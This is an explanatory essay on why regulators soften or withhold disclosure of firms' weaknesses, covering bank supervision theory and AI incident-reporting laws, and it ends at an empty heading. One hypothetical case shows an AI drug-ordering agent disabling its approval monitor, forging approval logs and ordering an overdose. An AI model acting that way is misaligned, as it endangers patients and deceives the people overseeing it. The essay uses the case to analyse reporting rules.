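# Why regulators hold back disclosures that expose weak firms, and what this means for AI incident reporting

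## What does it mean for a regulator to soften a disclosure rule?

Governments often require companies to report their own failures. In the United States, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, and medical device makers must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. A disclosure rule is a legal duty to hand over information or publish it. The information often reveals a weakness, meaning a fact that lowers confidence in a firm's safety, security or solvency, such as an accident, a failed test or an order from a supervisor.

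Firms have an obvious reason to keep such facts quiet, and regulators can have reasons too. Announcing a bank's losses may start a run on the bank, and an agency that announces a safety failure may have to explain why it did not step in earlier. Some disclosure rules reveal less than they seem to because they have been softened, for example to allow a long delay or to keep the reports from the public.

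Such rules are new to artificial intelligence (AI). Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that by July 2025 only China and the European Union (EU) had adopted incident reporting duties for general-purpose AI, meaning systems, such as large language models, that people can use for many purposes. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Of the twenty countries covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, ten have no serious-incident reporting duty of their own. These ten include France and Germany, whose duties come from EU law.

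### Three flows of information

Information about a firm's weakness can pass from the firm to the regulator, from the firm to the public, or from the regulator to the public. A law can set strict rules for what firms tell the regulator without requiring anyone to tell the public. Customers may then be unaware of a weakness even though the firm filed every report on time.

Since 1986, American manufacturers have had to tell the public which toxic pollutants they release, by factory and by chemical. *Governance by Transparency*, the opening chapter of a book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes this requirement for firms to inform the public, and also a case in which regulators withheld information. In 2004, news reports revealed high levels of lead in Washington, D.C.'s drinking water, and federal and local officials admitted that they had known for years without telling the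 people drinking it. The city's own reports had assured customers, "Your Drinking Water Is Safe." Bank supervisors also seldom publish what they know. In *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt note that supervisors knew of problems at Silicon Valley Bank by December 2021, more than a year before the market did.

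Publishing a regulator's comments can affect companies that have already received them privately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reviews companies' financial reports and sends them comment letters. Duro's *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency* found that these letters had only a weak effect on companies' reporting while they stayed private, but appeared to work once the public could read them.

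For AI, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries separately on whether they have an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, arrangements for sharing information or notifying the public, and published records of particular incidents that officials have handled. A country could meet the first two criteria and publish nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services will issue a yearly report on incidents from 2027, but the report will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as CalMatters noted.

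### AI incidents and evaluation results

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or behaves in a way that shows a safety or security failure. A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters.

Suppose a company called Norwell sells hospitals a drug-ordering AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision). A built-in monitor pauses the agent whenever an order needs a pharmacist's approval. One night, with a backlog to clear, the agent disables the monitor, writes log entries for approvals nobody gave, and orders a blood thinner at ten times the right strength. A pharmacist notices the label the next morning and sends the delivery back, so no patient is harmed. Norwell's engineers then discover that the same model had switched off a monitor in 3 of 200 pre-release test runs.

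Whether Norwell's case counts as an AI incident depends on the definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they disagree on whether harm has to happen. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near harm, so Norwell's case belongs there. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" mostly does too. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Norwell's case probably meets neither the OECD nor the EU definition, because the pharmacist caught the problem before it caused harm.

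California's legal definition of a "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted, also mostly covers harm that has already happened. One clause, however, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Forged approvals might qualify, but Norwell would have to judge its own case and decide whether one wrong drug order has any bearing on a catastrophe of that size.

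Norwell would also have to be a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

The 3 bad runs in 200 are an evaluation result rather than an incident. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, and a poor result can expose a weakness before it harms anyone. The result may embarrass a firm more than the incident does, because it shows that the firm had warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, called for openness about tests done before a model's release. Such tests are early signs of how a model may affect society, but people may mistake them for assurances of safety. Readers therefore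 need to know how much time outside testers had with the model, whether the developer paid them and what they were free to disclose.

Tests before release miss some failures, however open companies are about them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that testers look for the failures they anticipate, under controlled conditions, while real use brings attacks and purposes that nobody planned for. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues base their case for incident reporting on the same point in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Bommasani and colleagues add that a reporting system can help a regulator learn of dangers it did not anticipate and alert the agency or company best placed to respond. Companies have not volunteered much of this information. In a 2024 index of fourteen major developers, cited in the California report, the average score for openness was 47% on risks, 31% on measures against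 those risks, and 15% on the effects of models once in use.

Incidents that cause no harm are also worth reporting. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system that recorded only major harm would miss nearly all of the evidence. The better evidence on whether reporting improves safety comes from outside AI. Wei and Heim cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because having to report breaches deterred careless practices. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because complaints are an imperfect measure of theft and a breach of customer records is easier to define than model misbehavior.

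### Five ways to soften a rule

A regulator can make a disclosure rule reveal less by changing its timing, threshold, content, audience or enforcement. Each change would affect the disclosure of Norwell's bad night differently.

If Norwell must report within a day, the regulator can warn other hospitals that use the same agent. With a six-month deadline, Norwell may sign up forty more hospitals before anyone outside the company hears about the forged approvals. Some delay makes reports more accurate, since engineers need time to find a cause. Wei and Heim suggest that firms send a quick first notice of a severe incident, which they can amend later. This is a simple form of staged disclosure, in which disclosures become more detailed or reach more people over time.

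A high reporting threshold softens a rule more than a late deadline does, because events below the threshold are never reported. If only death or injury counts, Norwell has nothing to file. Gaps in a threshold have the same effect. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite research finding that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

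When a rule requires little detail, a firm can be truthful and still reveal little. Norwell might write that its agent "placed an incorrect order, which hospital staff corrected", and leave out the monitor, the forged log and the test runs. *Governance by Transparency* compares two American disclosure rules with very different content. Car buyers got a rating of one to five stars for each model's risk of rolling over. In 2001, thirty models earned only one or two stars and one earned four; by 2005, only one earned two stars and twenty-four earned four. Publicity about rollover deaths was also pushing carmakers to improve, so the ratings were not the only cause. Water customers, by contrast, got technical documents, as much as a year out of date, which did not link contaminants to health risks or let them compare one town with another.

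Restricting who can see a report is different from hiding the facts altogether. Suppose that Norwell tells the regulator everything, and a year later the regulator announces only that it received one report from the health sector. Hospitals choosing a supplier still don't know about the weakness, although officials do. Under this arrangement, called confidential reporting, the recipient may not publish the report in a form that identifies the firm. Some people who want more disclosure favour a version of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes high-level public summaries about the models that companies use internally, with more detailed private reports to regulators or independent evaluators.

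Weak enforcement softens a rule without changing its wording. Norwell owes a full report within a day, files a vague one after four months, and gets only a reminder letter. Other firms may conclude that they can do the same. Compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, and Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of this in the reporting of vaccine reactions. Weak enforcement of a reporting duty is close to forbearance, which is a regulator's decision to act late, or not at all, on a weakness it knows about. In this case, forbearance would mean that the regulator reads about the disabled monitor and lets Norwell keep selling the agent unchanged.

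A disclosure rule's deadlines, thresholds, contents and audiences are usually written in a statute or guidance document that anyone can look up. Enforcement can be seen only in an agency's past actions, and confidentiality makes the record of those actions hard to inspect. Comparing legal texts will therefore tend to overstate how much firms disclose.

### Lawmakers and regulators

People often blame "the regulator" for a soft rule that a legislature wrote. Legislatures create the duty to report and decide who must report, what they must report, by when, and the penalty for breaking the rule. Regulators draft guidance, receive the reports, decide what to pass on within the limits of the law, and pursue firms that do not comply.

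California lawmakers greatly narrowed SB 53 before any agency had an incident report to withhold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists changes that answered opponents' concerns. Lawmakers limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state also has no single regulator to blame. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, the Attorney General enforces the penalties, and the Department of Technology advises the legislature on which developers the law should cover.

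The difference matters for motive. An agency that has overseen a firm for years has a record to defend, and bad news about the firm may reflect badly on the agency. A legislator who narrows a bill has no such record, but may have other reasons to be lenient with an industry.

### Reluctance or something else?

A soft rule may reflect officials' reluctance to expose weak firms, or it may reflect sensible design. Bommasani and colleagues argue for more transparency, yet they advise governments to begin with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones. They would also allow confidential reports to the government, to protect proprietary information. A government that followed this advice would have a high reporting threshold and a restricted audience, even if no official was afraid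 of exposing weak firms.

The purpose of a reporting system matters too. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting for learning, which helps an industry avoid repeating accidents, from reporting for accountability, which leads to corrections or penalties. One system can rarely do both, because a firm that expects its report to lead to a fine has good reason not to volunteer it. A lenient system may therefore work well for learning but look weak to someone who wants companies to answer for harm.

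Lobbying is another explanation for softened rules. *Governance by Transparency* observes that organisations that must disclose information usually have more motive and ability to influence the rules than the people who would use it. Disclosure policies are therefore more likely to weaken than to improve, unless there is a crisis, an effective advocate for users or a firm that gains from openness. Lobbying by water authorities and careless planning by policymakers both weakened the contaminant reports.

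These explanations lead to different expectations. If officials fear exposing weakness, a rule should be softest about the facts that identify a troubled firm, and should soften further when a firm is in trouble. If lobbying is responsible, the softened parts should match what companies asked for. If the problem is an agency's workload or inexperience, the rule should tighten as the agency gains staff and experience. More than one explanation can be true of the same rule, because a firm may ask to withhold information that its regulator also wants withheld.

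## Why might a regulator withhold bad news to protect the public?

Economists have worked out the public-interest case for withholding bad news mostly by studying banks. The subject became pressing after the 2008 financial crisis, when the US Federal Reserve began publishing the results of stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. The results of ordinary bank examinations stayed confidential.

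The better reasons for a regulator to withhold bad news about a bank are that publishing it could harm depositors and other banks, and that examiners might learn less as a result. The bank's own objections are not necessarily reasons for the regulator to stay quiet. If published information helps the bank's competitors, for example, they gain roughly what the bank loses. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, set this loss aside because it should not sway a regulator who cares about the economy as a whole.

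### Runs and contagion

A bank lends money for years at a time and funds the loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice. Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits, keeps $10 million in cash and lends out the rest. If customers ask for $30 million in one week, the bank must sell loans quickly, probably at a loss, and there may not be enough left for the customers who waited. So even a depositor who believes the bank is sound should withdraw if everyone else is about to.

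An official announcement of weakness reaches all depositors at once, and each knows that the others have heard it. Itay Goldstein, one of the two economists above, told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online publication, that markets tend to amplify bad news for this reason. If depositors rush to withdraw their money, a bank with good loans and a temporary shortage of cash can fail.

One bank's trouble can spread to sound banks. Banks hold deposits with one another, so one bank's failure can cost the others money. Creditors may also wonder what else the regulator has missed. Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, cites a model in which news of troubled banks starts a wider panic by undermining confidence in the regulator. Supervisors still cite the risk of runs as a reason for secrecy. In a proposed rule of August 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency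 (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, warned that poorly controlled disclosure could drive away a bank's customers and investors and lead to a run.

Silence can also cause a panic. *Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2015) models how both disclosure and silence can do so. Banks in the model hold long-term investments and depend on investors to keep renewing short-term loans. Investors know how healthy the banks are on average, but only the regulator knows which ones are weak.

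When banks are strong on average, investors will lend to a bank without specific information about it, and the regulator does best to disclose nothing. If investors can't tell a few weak banks from the strong ones, the strong banks' risk of a run hardly rises, and the weak banks' risk falls greatly. Once the average falls below a certain level, investors who can't tell the banks apart run from all of them. The regulator should then publish each bank's condition so that the strong banks can keep their funding.

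A policy of publishing only in bad times is hard to carry out, because investors infer from publication that times are bad and are reassured by silence. A regulator who sees conditions getting worse is therefore tempted to stay quiet a little longer. Investors who understand this temptation find silence less reassuring and are quicker to run. Bouvard and colleagues find that a regulator deciding case by case withholds information in more situations than it would have chosen in advance, and that this makes a system-wide run more likely, even if the regulator sincerely wants to prevent one.

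Bouvard and colleagues connect this problem with complaints that some stress tests were too lenient. Irish banks passed a European test in 2010. A year later, tests run largely by outside advisers showed that they needed €24 billion in new capital (owners' money that can absorb losses). In *Stress Tests*, published by the Smith School of Business, Pierre Chaigneau suggests that independence from political pressure might help regulators keep to a disclosure policy, as it helped central banks keep inflation low.

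A regulator can also publish some results without naming every weak bank. In one version of the Bouvard model, the regulator publishes figures for the whole system after a moderate shock and adds results for each bank only after a severe one. Goldstein advises announcing a bank's problem together with the steps that will fix it, and publishing only system-wide results if no such steps are ready.

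The 2009 American stress test followed the first part of this advice. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains that the government tested the 19 largest banks and required those without a big enough buffer to raise capital, from private investors if possible and from the government if necessary. Investors learned about each shortfall and its remedy together. The Federal Reserve did, however, withhold the names of banks that had used its special lending facilities.

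The promise of government capital may account for much of the calm that followed the 2009 stress test, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of openness alone, though it is often treated as a success for it. Later research found that investors learn something new from stress test results and that the results move market prices, but these findings do not settle whether publication does more good than harm.

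### Market discipline

The fear of losing investors can also keep a bank's managers careful. If investors can see that a bank is taking large risks, they charge it more to borrow or refuse to lend, which gives its managers a reason to take fewer risks. Goldstein and Sapra treat this market discipline as a main benefit of publishing stress test results.

Goldstein and Sapra's example is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations had made fixed-rate mortgages and funded them with deposits whose rates could rise. When deposit rates rose above mortgage rates, the associations were in serious trouble, but their accounts still listed the mortgages at their original values, so the losses appeared only gradually. Goldstein and Sapra argue that accounts based on market prices would have shown the problem much earlier, and that the government could have resolved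 it at lower cost.

Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt make a similar argument about Silicon Valley Bank on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. If the public had known more about the bank's investments and uninsured deposits, outsiders might have raised alarms about risks that regulators were missing. An earlier alarm might also have started the run sooner, though perhaps with smaller losses to cover.

Publication puts pressure on supervisors too. If officials have committed to publish what they find, depositors have less reason to suspect them of quietly tolerating weak banks. In 2009, American supervisors said in advance what a bank needed to pass their stress test and what would happen if it fell short. Goldstein and Sapra think this may have mattered more than the results. They contrast it with the European tests of 2010, which did little to improve the supervisors' credibility.

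Market discipline can itself cause problems. A manager who worries about the next published result may prefer loans that pay off quickly to better loans that take longer, or may put too much effort into passing the test. Disclosure can also reduce what regulators learn from market prices, because traders have less reason to research a bank if an official report is about to make their research worthless. Goldstein and Sapra still favour publishing stress test results, because they expect the gain in financial stability to outweigh these problems, but they advise more caution with details about individual banks.

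### Lost insurance

Publishing bad news can do harm even if nobody panics, because people can share a risk only while they do not know whom it will hit. Chaigneau compares the problem to fire insurance. If everyone knew that your house would burn down next year, nobody would insure it. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

Banks share risks in a similar way. A bank that runs short of cash can withdraw money it has deposited with other banks, and those banks can do the same when they run short. If a regulator announces in advance which banks will run short, the others have no reason to make this arrangement with them.

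Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, worked out how much a regulator should reveal when this is the main concern. Each bank in their model owns an asset, which it can sell for whatever buyers expect the asset to be worth. In the simplest version, the regulator knows what each asset is worth and the banks themselves do not. Suppose also that a bank survives only if buyers will pay at least 1. (In the full model, a bank that keeps its asset may still be lucky and end up above 1.)

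Suppose there are 100 banks, half with assets worth 1.4 and half with assets worth 0.8. If the regulator says nothing, buyers pay the average, 1.1, and every bank survives. On average, the buyers get what they paid for. If the regulator publishes each bank's value, buyers offer the weak banks only 0.8, and those banks fail.

Now suppose times are worse, and the assets are worth 1.2 at half of the banks and 0.6 at the other half. The average is 0.9, so if the regulator says nothing, every bank fails. Full publication saves the 50 strong banks. The regulator can save more by giving a passing grade to all the strong banks and half of the weak ones. The 75 passing banks then have assets worth 50 × 1.2 + 25 × 0.6 = 75, an average of 1, so buyers pay 1 and all 75 survive. If the regulator passed one more weak bank, the average would drop below 1 and all 76 would fail.

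| What the regulator publishes | Survivors when assets are worth 1.4 or 0.8 | Survivors when assets are worth 1.2 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Every bank's value | 50 | 50 |
| A pass for all strong banks and half of the weak | 75 | 75 |

With a passing grade, the regulator deliberately tells buyers only that the group is worth 1 on average, not which banks in it are weak. Buyers have to trust the regulator to pass only as many weak banks as it said it would. Goldstein and Leitner assume that it can commit to its rule in advance, but Bouvard and colleagues' work on the temptation to stay quiet suggests that this is a strong assumption.

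Passing a very weak bank uses up more of the strong banks' surplus, but such a bank is also the most likely to fail without help. The regulator should therefore weigh the benefit of passing each bank against the surplus it uses. If the unpredictable part of a bank's fortunes follows a normal distribution, the best rule is to pass every bank above some cutoff. With other distributions, the best rule can pass the weakest banks but not those in the middle.

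The case for silence is weaker when banks know what their own assets are worth. A bank whose asset is worth 1.4 may refuse to sell for 1.1, since it would give up 0.3 for protection against a shortfall it thinks unlikely. If all the strong banks refuse, only assets worth 0.8 are left for sale, and staying silent no longer protects the weak banks. The regulator then has to reveal more, for example by sorting banks into several groups so that the strongest can get a higher price.

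Goldstein and Leitner also consider a regulator that is not allowed to choose banks at random or to leave a strong bank worse off than a weaker one. Under those limits, full disclosure is sometimes better than any other policy. The Hirshleifer effect is therefore a better reason to withhold something only the regulator has discovered, such as a bank's exposure to trouble at other banks, than a problem the bank's managers already know about.

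### What banks tell their examiners

Examiners cannot see everything that happens inside a bank, so they depend on the bank to tell them the rest. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argues that publishing this information makes it harder to collect. A bank that admits a problem has to deal with its supervisor, and also with the market's reaction if the supervisor publishes. This matters little to a healthy bank, but a bank in trouble may decide to tell its supervisor less when the supervisor most needs to know.

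Prescott's argument also explains why US law forbids banks to publish their own ratings. Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. If banks were free to publish, those rated 1 would do so at once. Investors would then assume that every silent bank had a 2 or worse, so the banks rated 2 would publish to avoid being taken for a 3. This would continue down the scale until investors could identify the weakest banks by their silence. Allowing banks to publish therefore has nearly the same effect as making the supervisor publish. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* objects that this secrecy overrides public companies' ordinary duty to disclose serious problems.

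Prescott thinks some test results should be public. He and Slivinski supported publishing the 2009 stress test because its purpose was to restore investors' confidence, which private results could not have done. Routine examinations are instead meant to protect taxpayers from the cost of insuring deposits, and for that supervisors need banks to cooperate.

The OCC expects that banks would be less candid with it if the public might see what they shared, and that its own examiners would find it harder to give the blunt criticism that gets problems fixed.

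### Why secrecy leads to forbearance

Mitchell Berlin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepts that publication makes banks less honest and asks what a regulator has to give up to keep them honest. In Prescott's model, whatever the supervisor does to a weak bank stays secret. But after a stress test, investors can see that a bank has had to cut its dividend or raise capital. Keeping the test result confidential therefore doesn't fully protect a bank that admits it is weak, because investors can infer the weakness from the regulator's response.

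Berlin imagines strong and weak banks that borrow to make risky investments. A strong bank always manages its investment carefully, but a weak bank does so only if its owners have enough of their own money at stake. The regulator would therefore like the weak bank to raise capital, which the bank would rather avoid because capital is expensive.

Each bank knows whether it is strong or weak and tells the regulator, truthfully or not. Under a policy of secrecy, the regulator checks every bank that claims to be strong. It cannot punish a liar severely. The worst it can do is make the bank raise the capital that it should have raised anyway. Whether a weak bank tells the truth then depends on three probabilities:

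- m is the probability that the regulator's check reveals the bank's true condition. A regulator with a good model of the banks it supervises has a high m.
- p_h is the probability that the regulator lets a bank operate without new capital when it takes the bank to be strong.
- p_l is the probability that the regulator lets a bank operate without new capital when the bank has admitted that it is weak.

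Consider a weak bank that lies. The check exposes the lie with probability m, and the bank must raise capital. With probability 1 − m the check finds nothing, and the regulator treats the bank as strong. The liar's chance of avoiding new capital is therefore (1 − m)p_h. An honest weak bank's chance is p_l. The bank will tell the truth only if honesty gives it at least as good a chance as lying:

p_l ≥ (1 − m)p_h

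Suppose the check works 70% of the time (m = 0.7) and the regulator never asks an apparently strong bank for more capital (p_h = 1). A lie then succeeds 30% of the time, so the regulator must let honest weak banks off at least 30% of the time. That minimum would be 10% if the check worked 90% of the time, and 60% if it worked only 40% of the time.

Letting a bank off in this way is called forbearance. In practice, the regulator would probably give the bank extra time to raise the money. In Berlin's model, a regulator who cares only about the public good commits to forbearance in advance so that banks will tell it the truth. Berlin points out that forbearance need not come from political pressure or a wish to hide past mistakes.

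Investors cannot hear the confessions, but they can work out what the regulator is doing. Suppose there are 100 strong banks and 100 weak ones, with m = 0.7 and p_h = 1 as before. The 100 strong banks raise no new capital, and neither do the 30 weak banks that the regulator has let off. Anyone who lends to one of these 130 banks has a 23% chance of lending to a weak one, and so charges a higher interest rate. The regulator's leniency toward weak banks therefore raises borrowing costs for strong ones.

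If the regulator publishes everything, a weak bank gains nothing by admitting it is weak, because the regulator will announce its weakness and make it raise capital. So all 200 banks claim to be strong, and the regulator has to check them all. The checks identify 70 strong banks, which carry on as before, and 70 weak banks, which must raise capital. The regulator learns nothing about the other 60. To be safe, it makes all 60 raise capital, including 30 strong banks that don't need it.

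Secrecy in this example leaves 30 weak banks with too little capital. Disclosure leaves none, but it burdens 30 strong banks and requires 100 more checks. Berlin's comparison of the two policies amounts to this:

Advantage of disclosure = (1 − m) × (harm from lenient treatment of weak banks − cost of the capital that unidentified banks must raise) − cost of the extra checks

Berlin assumes that leniency does more harm than unnecessary capital. A poor model makes 1 − m large, which gives the harm from leniency more weight, so disclosure is better. With a nearly perfect model, the regulator makes few mistakes under either policy, so secrecy is better because it requires fewer checks. If unnecessary capital did more harm than leniency, secrecy would always be better.

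The result complicates the usual defence of confidentiality. A regulator with a poor model seems to most need banks to be frank, yet it has to offer them the most leniency in return. If its model is bad enough, even a regulator that keeps everything secret should stop offering leniency for honesty and make every bank raise capital.

*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes another way to keep banks honest, which is to raise the penalties for misleading supervisors and publish the information. Banks have reasons to mislead supervisors even when nothing is published, so supervisors need such penalties in any case. The post also criticizes Prescott for leaving out the benefits of market discipline.

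Berlin doubts that a regulator acting for the public would impose a very large penalty on a bank for a misleading answer, since the penalty would do a lot of damage. If regulators could impose such penalties, secrecy would always be the better policy in his model, because they would have to give up almost nothing to get honest answers. But market discipline plays little part in the model. Capital requirements make a weak bank careful, so the model can't show how much publicity would add.

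There is more theory than evidence on whether publishing examination findings makes banks less candid. Prescott and Berlin both predict banks' responses from assumptions about what banks want, and neither measures how much less banks tell examiners when the findings will become public. The CLS post notes that there is little research on the costs and benefits of publishing more information from examinations.

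Even so, American bank regulators have begun to reconsider their confidentiality rules. The OCC wrote in its August 2026 proposal that the current framework "generally over prioritizes confidentiality" and gives too little weight to the agency's accountability. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, published a similar proposal in June. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), comments on both were due by October 5.

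The OCC's proposed changes would mostly help banks' business partners. For example, banks could share supervisory information with affiliates and possible merger partners without asking permission first. *Bank Supervision* (2026), an OCC bulletin on the proposal, also mentions releasing some supervisory information once it is old enough. Depositors would still have no way to find out what examiners currently think of a bank.

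## Do regulators also withhold bad news to protect themselves?

When a bank fails, people ask what its supervisor was doing. Officials may have licensed the wrong people, or examiners may have missed the problem for years. Exposing a weak bank invites that question sooner, so regulators have a self-interested reason to keep quiet as well as public-interest ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a supervisor is withholding bad news to prevent a bank run or to avoid a hearing in Congress, because either way the supervisor will cite confidence in the banking system. But the two motives should lead to different behavior in some situations, and a 1989 change in American law gave economists a chance to look for that difference.

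### Blame for a failure

Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor presented the best-known version of this idea in a 1993 article, *Self-Interested Bank Regulation*. The public cannot watch a regulator work, so it judges the regulator's skill by results, and closing a bank is a highly visible bad result. A regulator concerned about their career may therefore keep a failing bank open longer than taxpayers would want. In *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), Boot and Thakor described this as a conflict of interest between regulators and taxpayers, and added that it is harder to contain now that regulators have more ways to deal with a troubled bank.

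If regulators withhold bad news to protect themselves, they should be slowest to disclose problems they ought to have caught, and more open about problems left by a previous chairman or another agency. Fear of bank runs would not explain this difference, because depositors who are about to lose money care little about who was at fault.

### One bad bank casts doubt on the others

Exposing one bank can also hurt banks that have no financial ties to it. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, model two banks that share a regulator but do not lend to each other and have unrelated investments. Depositors have no insurance and cannot tell a sound bank from an unsound one, so they rely on the regulator to license sound banks. They do not know how good the regulator is at this.

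Some invented numbers show what one failure can do. Suppose depositors think the regulator is as likely to be good at its job as bad. A good regulator's banks are sound 90% of the time, and a bad regulator's only half the time. Sound banks fail 10% of the time and unsound banks 50% of the time. A good regulator's banks then fail 14% of the time overall, and a bad regulator's 30%. When the first bank fails, depositors lower their estimate of the chance that they have a good regulator from 50% to 32%:

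0.14 / (0.14 + 0.30) ≈ 0.32

Depositors also lower their estimate of the second bank's chance of success, from 78% to 75%. If a successful bank pays back $1.30 for each dollar and a failed one pays nothing, the average value of a one-dollar deposit drops from $1.01 to 98 cents. Depositors would now do better to keep their money at home, so the second bank loses its funding although nothing about it has changed.

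The loss is wasteful because the second bank was still worth having. Suppose its investments return $1.40 per dollar invested when they succeed, and the bank keeps 10 cents of that. On average, they would still return $1.05 per dollar, less a small management cost. Depositors ignore the bank's share when deciding whether to leave, but a regulator acting for the public counts it.

Now suppose the regulator audits the first bank before it fails and finds that it is unsound. Closing the bank at once would recover more money than leaving it open. It would also tell depositors that the regulator had licensed a bad bank. If the regulator can protect the second bank by staying silent, Morrison and White's rule is to do so when:

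loss from leaving the unsound bank open < value of keeping the other bank in business

Sometimes the regulator's reputation is so fragile that the first bank's eventual failure would cause a run anyway. Silence then helps only if the unsound bank survives by luck, so the regulator has to multiply the right-hand side by the probability of that. Morrison and White call staying silent in this situation gambling for resurrection.

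Morrison and White find a case for secret leniency toward bad banks when public trust in the regulator is neither complete nor very low. A regulator that the public trusts completely doesn't need secrecy, because its reputation can survive closing a bad bank. A regulator may have to give up secrecy if the public hardly trusts it, because people will then deposit money only if they know that it must expose and close bad banks.

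Morrison and White apply their argument to the British banking crisis of 2007–08. Northern Rock suffered a run after the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it. Two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, received secret loans and did not suffer runs. When the loans were revealed, an opposition politician called the secrecy a "shocking cover-up", but Morrison and White think it served the public. The three banks' circumstances differed, so comparing them cannot show who is right.

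Their American example ended worse, with the failure of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, in 1984. The OCC had known about the bank's problems for some time and had done little to restrain it. When a run began that May, the agency's head, the Comptroller, broke with its usual practice of not commenting on individual banks. He denied that the agency had sought help for Continental and said it knew of no significant change in the bank's operations that would explain the rumours.

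Morrison and White's theory also predicts which banks a regulator will protect. The regulator should be more lenient with large banks, which it has watched more closely, and with banks it has supervised for a long time. It should be tougher on new and foreign banks, whose failure reveals less about its work. Fear of runs would explain leniency toward large banks equally well, but not leniency toward long-supervised ones, because a new bank of the same size could start just as bad a run. Morrison and White do not test these predictions.

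Their regulator, unlike Boot and Thakor's, is unselfish. It protects its reputation because the banking system depends on it, and it stops withholding information when disclosure wouldn't damage that reputation. Evidence that a regulator cares about its reputation is therefore not enough to show that it is acting out of self-interest.

### Serving the industry

An agency may also keep quiet because the firms it regulates want it to. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often shape regulation to their own benefit, since they have more at stake than the public does. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman added that officials need support from customers too, so the industry often gets what it wants, but not always. He expected regulation to favour producers more in bad times and customers more in good times.

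If regulatory capture explains the secrecy, regulators should hide whatever firms want hidden, including facts too minor to start a run and facts that reflect well on the agency. They should also be more lenient where the industry has more political weight. There is some evidence of this leniency in American banking. When state and federal examiners rate the same bank, the state examiners tend to give it better marks, which researchers attribute to local economic and social pressure. But capture is a harsh word for this if a state official goes easy on a bank because the town needs its loans.

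Self-protection and capture can lead a regulator to act in opposite ways. After a scandal, the banks would still like to be left alone, but their regulator may badly want to look tough.

### The 1985 proposal

American bank regulators have been able to issue formal enforcement orders since 1966. An order might require a bank to raise capital or stop a risky kind of lending, and a bank that disobeys can face fines or lose its deposit insurance. Regulators generally issue orders only after private requests have failed. Until 1989, they did not have to make the orders public.

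The first attempt to change this came from a regulator. *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) describes how bank failures in the 1980s drained the insurance fund of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Continental Illinois alone cost it $1.1 billion. The FDIC's chairman, William Isaac, wanted depositors to do more to police banks, and in 1985 the agency proposed to publish its enforcement orders. It received 768 comment letters, 57 of them in support. Banks warned that publication would cause runs, and the proposal stalled.

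This seems to fit Stigler's explanation better than Boot and Thakor's. The FDIC offered to publish its own orders, and the industry persuaded it not to. But the FDIC was an unusual regulator because it had to pay when an insured bank failed. It stood to save money if depositors left risky banks early, and that may have mattered more to it than avoiding some embarrassment.

In August 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA). It required bank regulators to publish every final enforcement order, as well as any later change to an order and any notice ending one.

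### What depositors did

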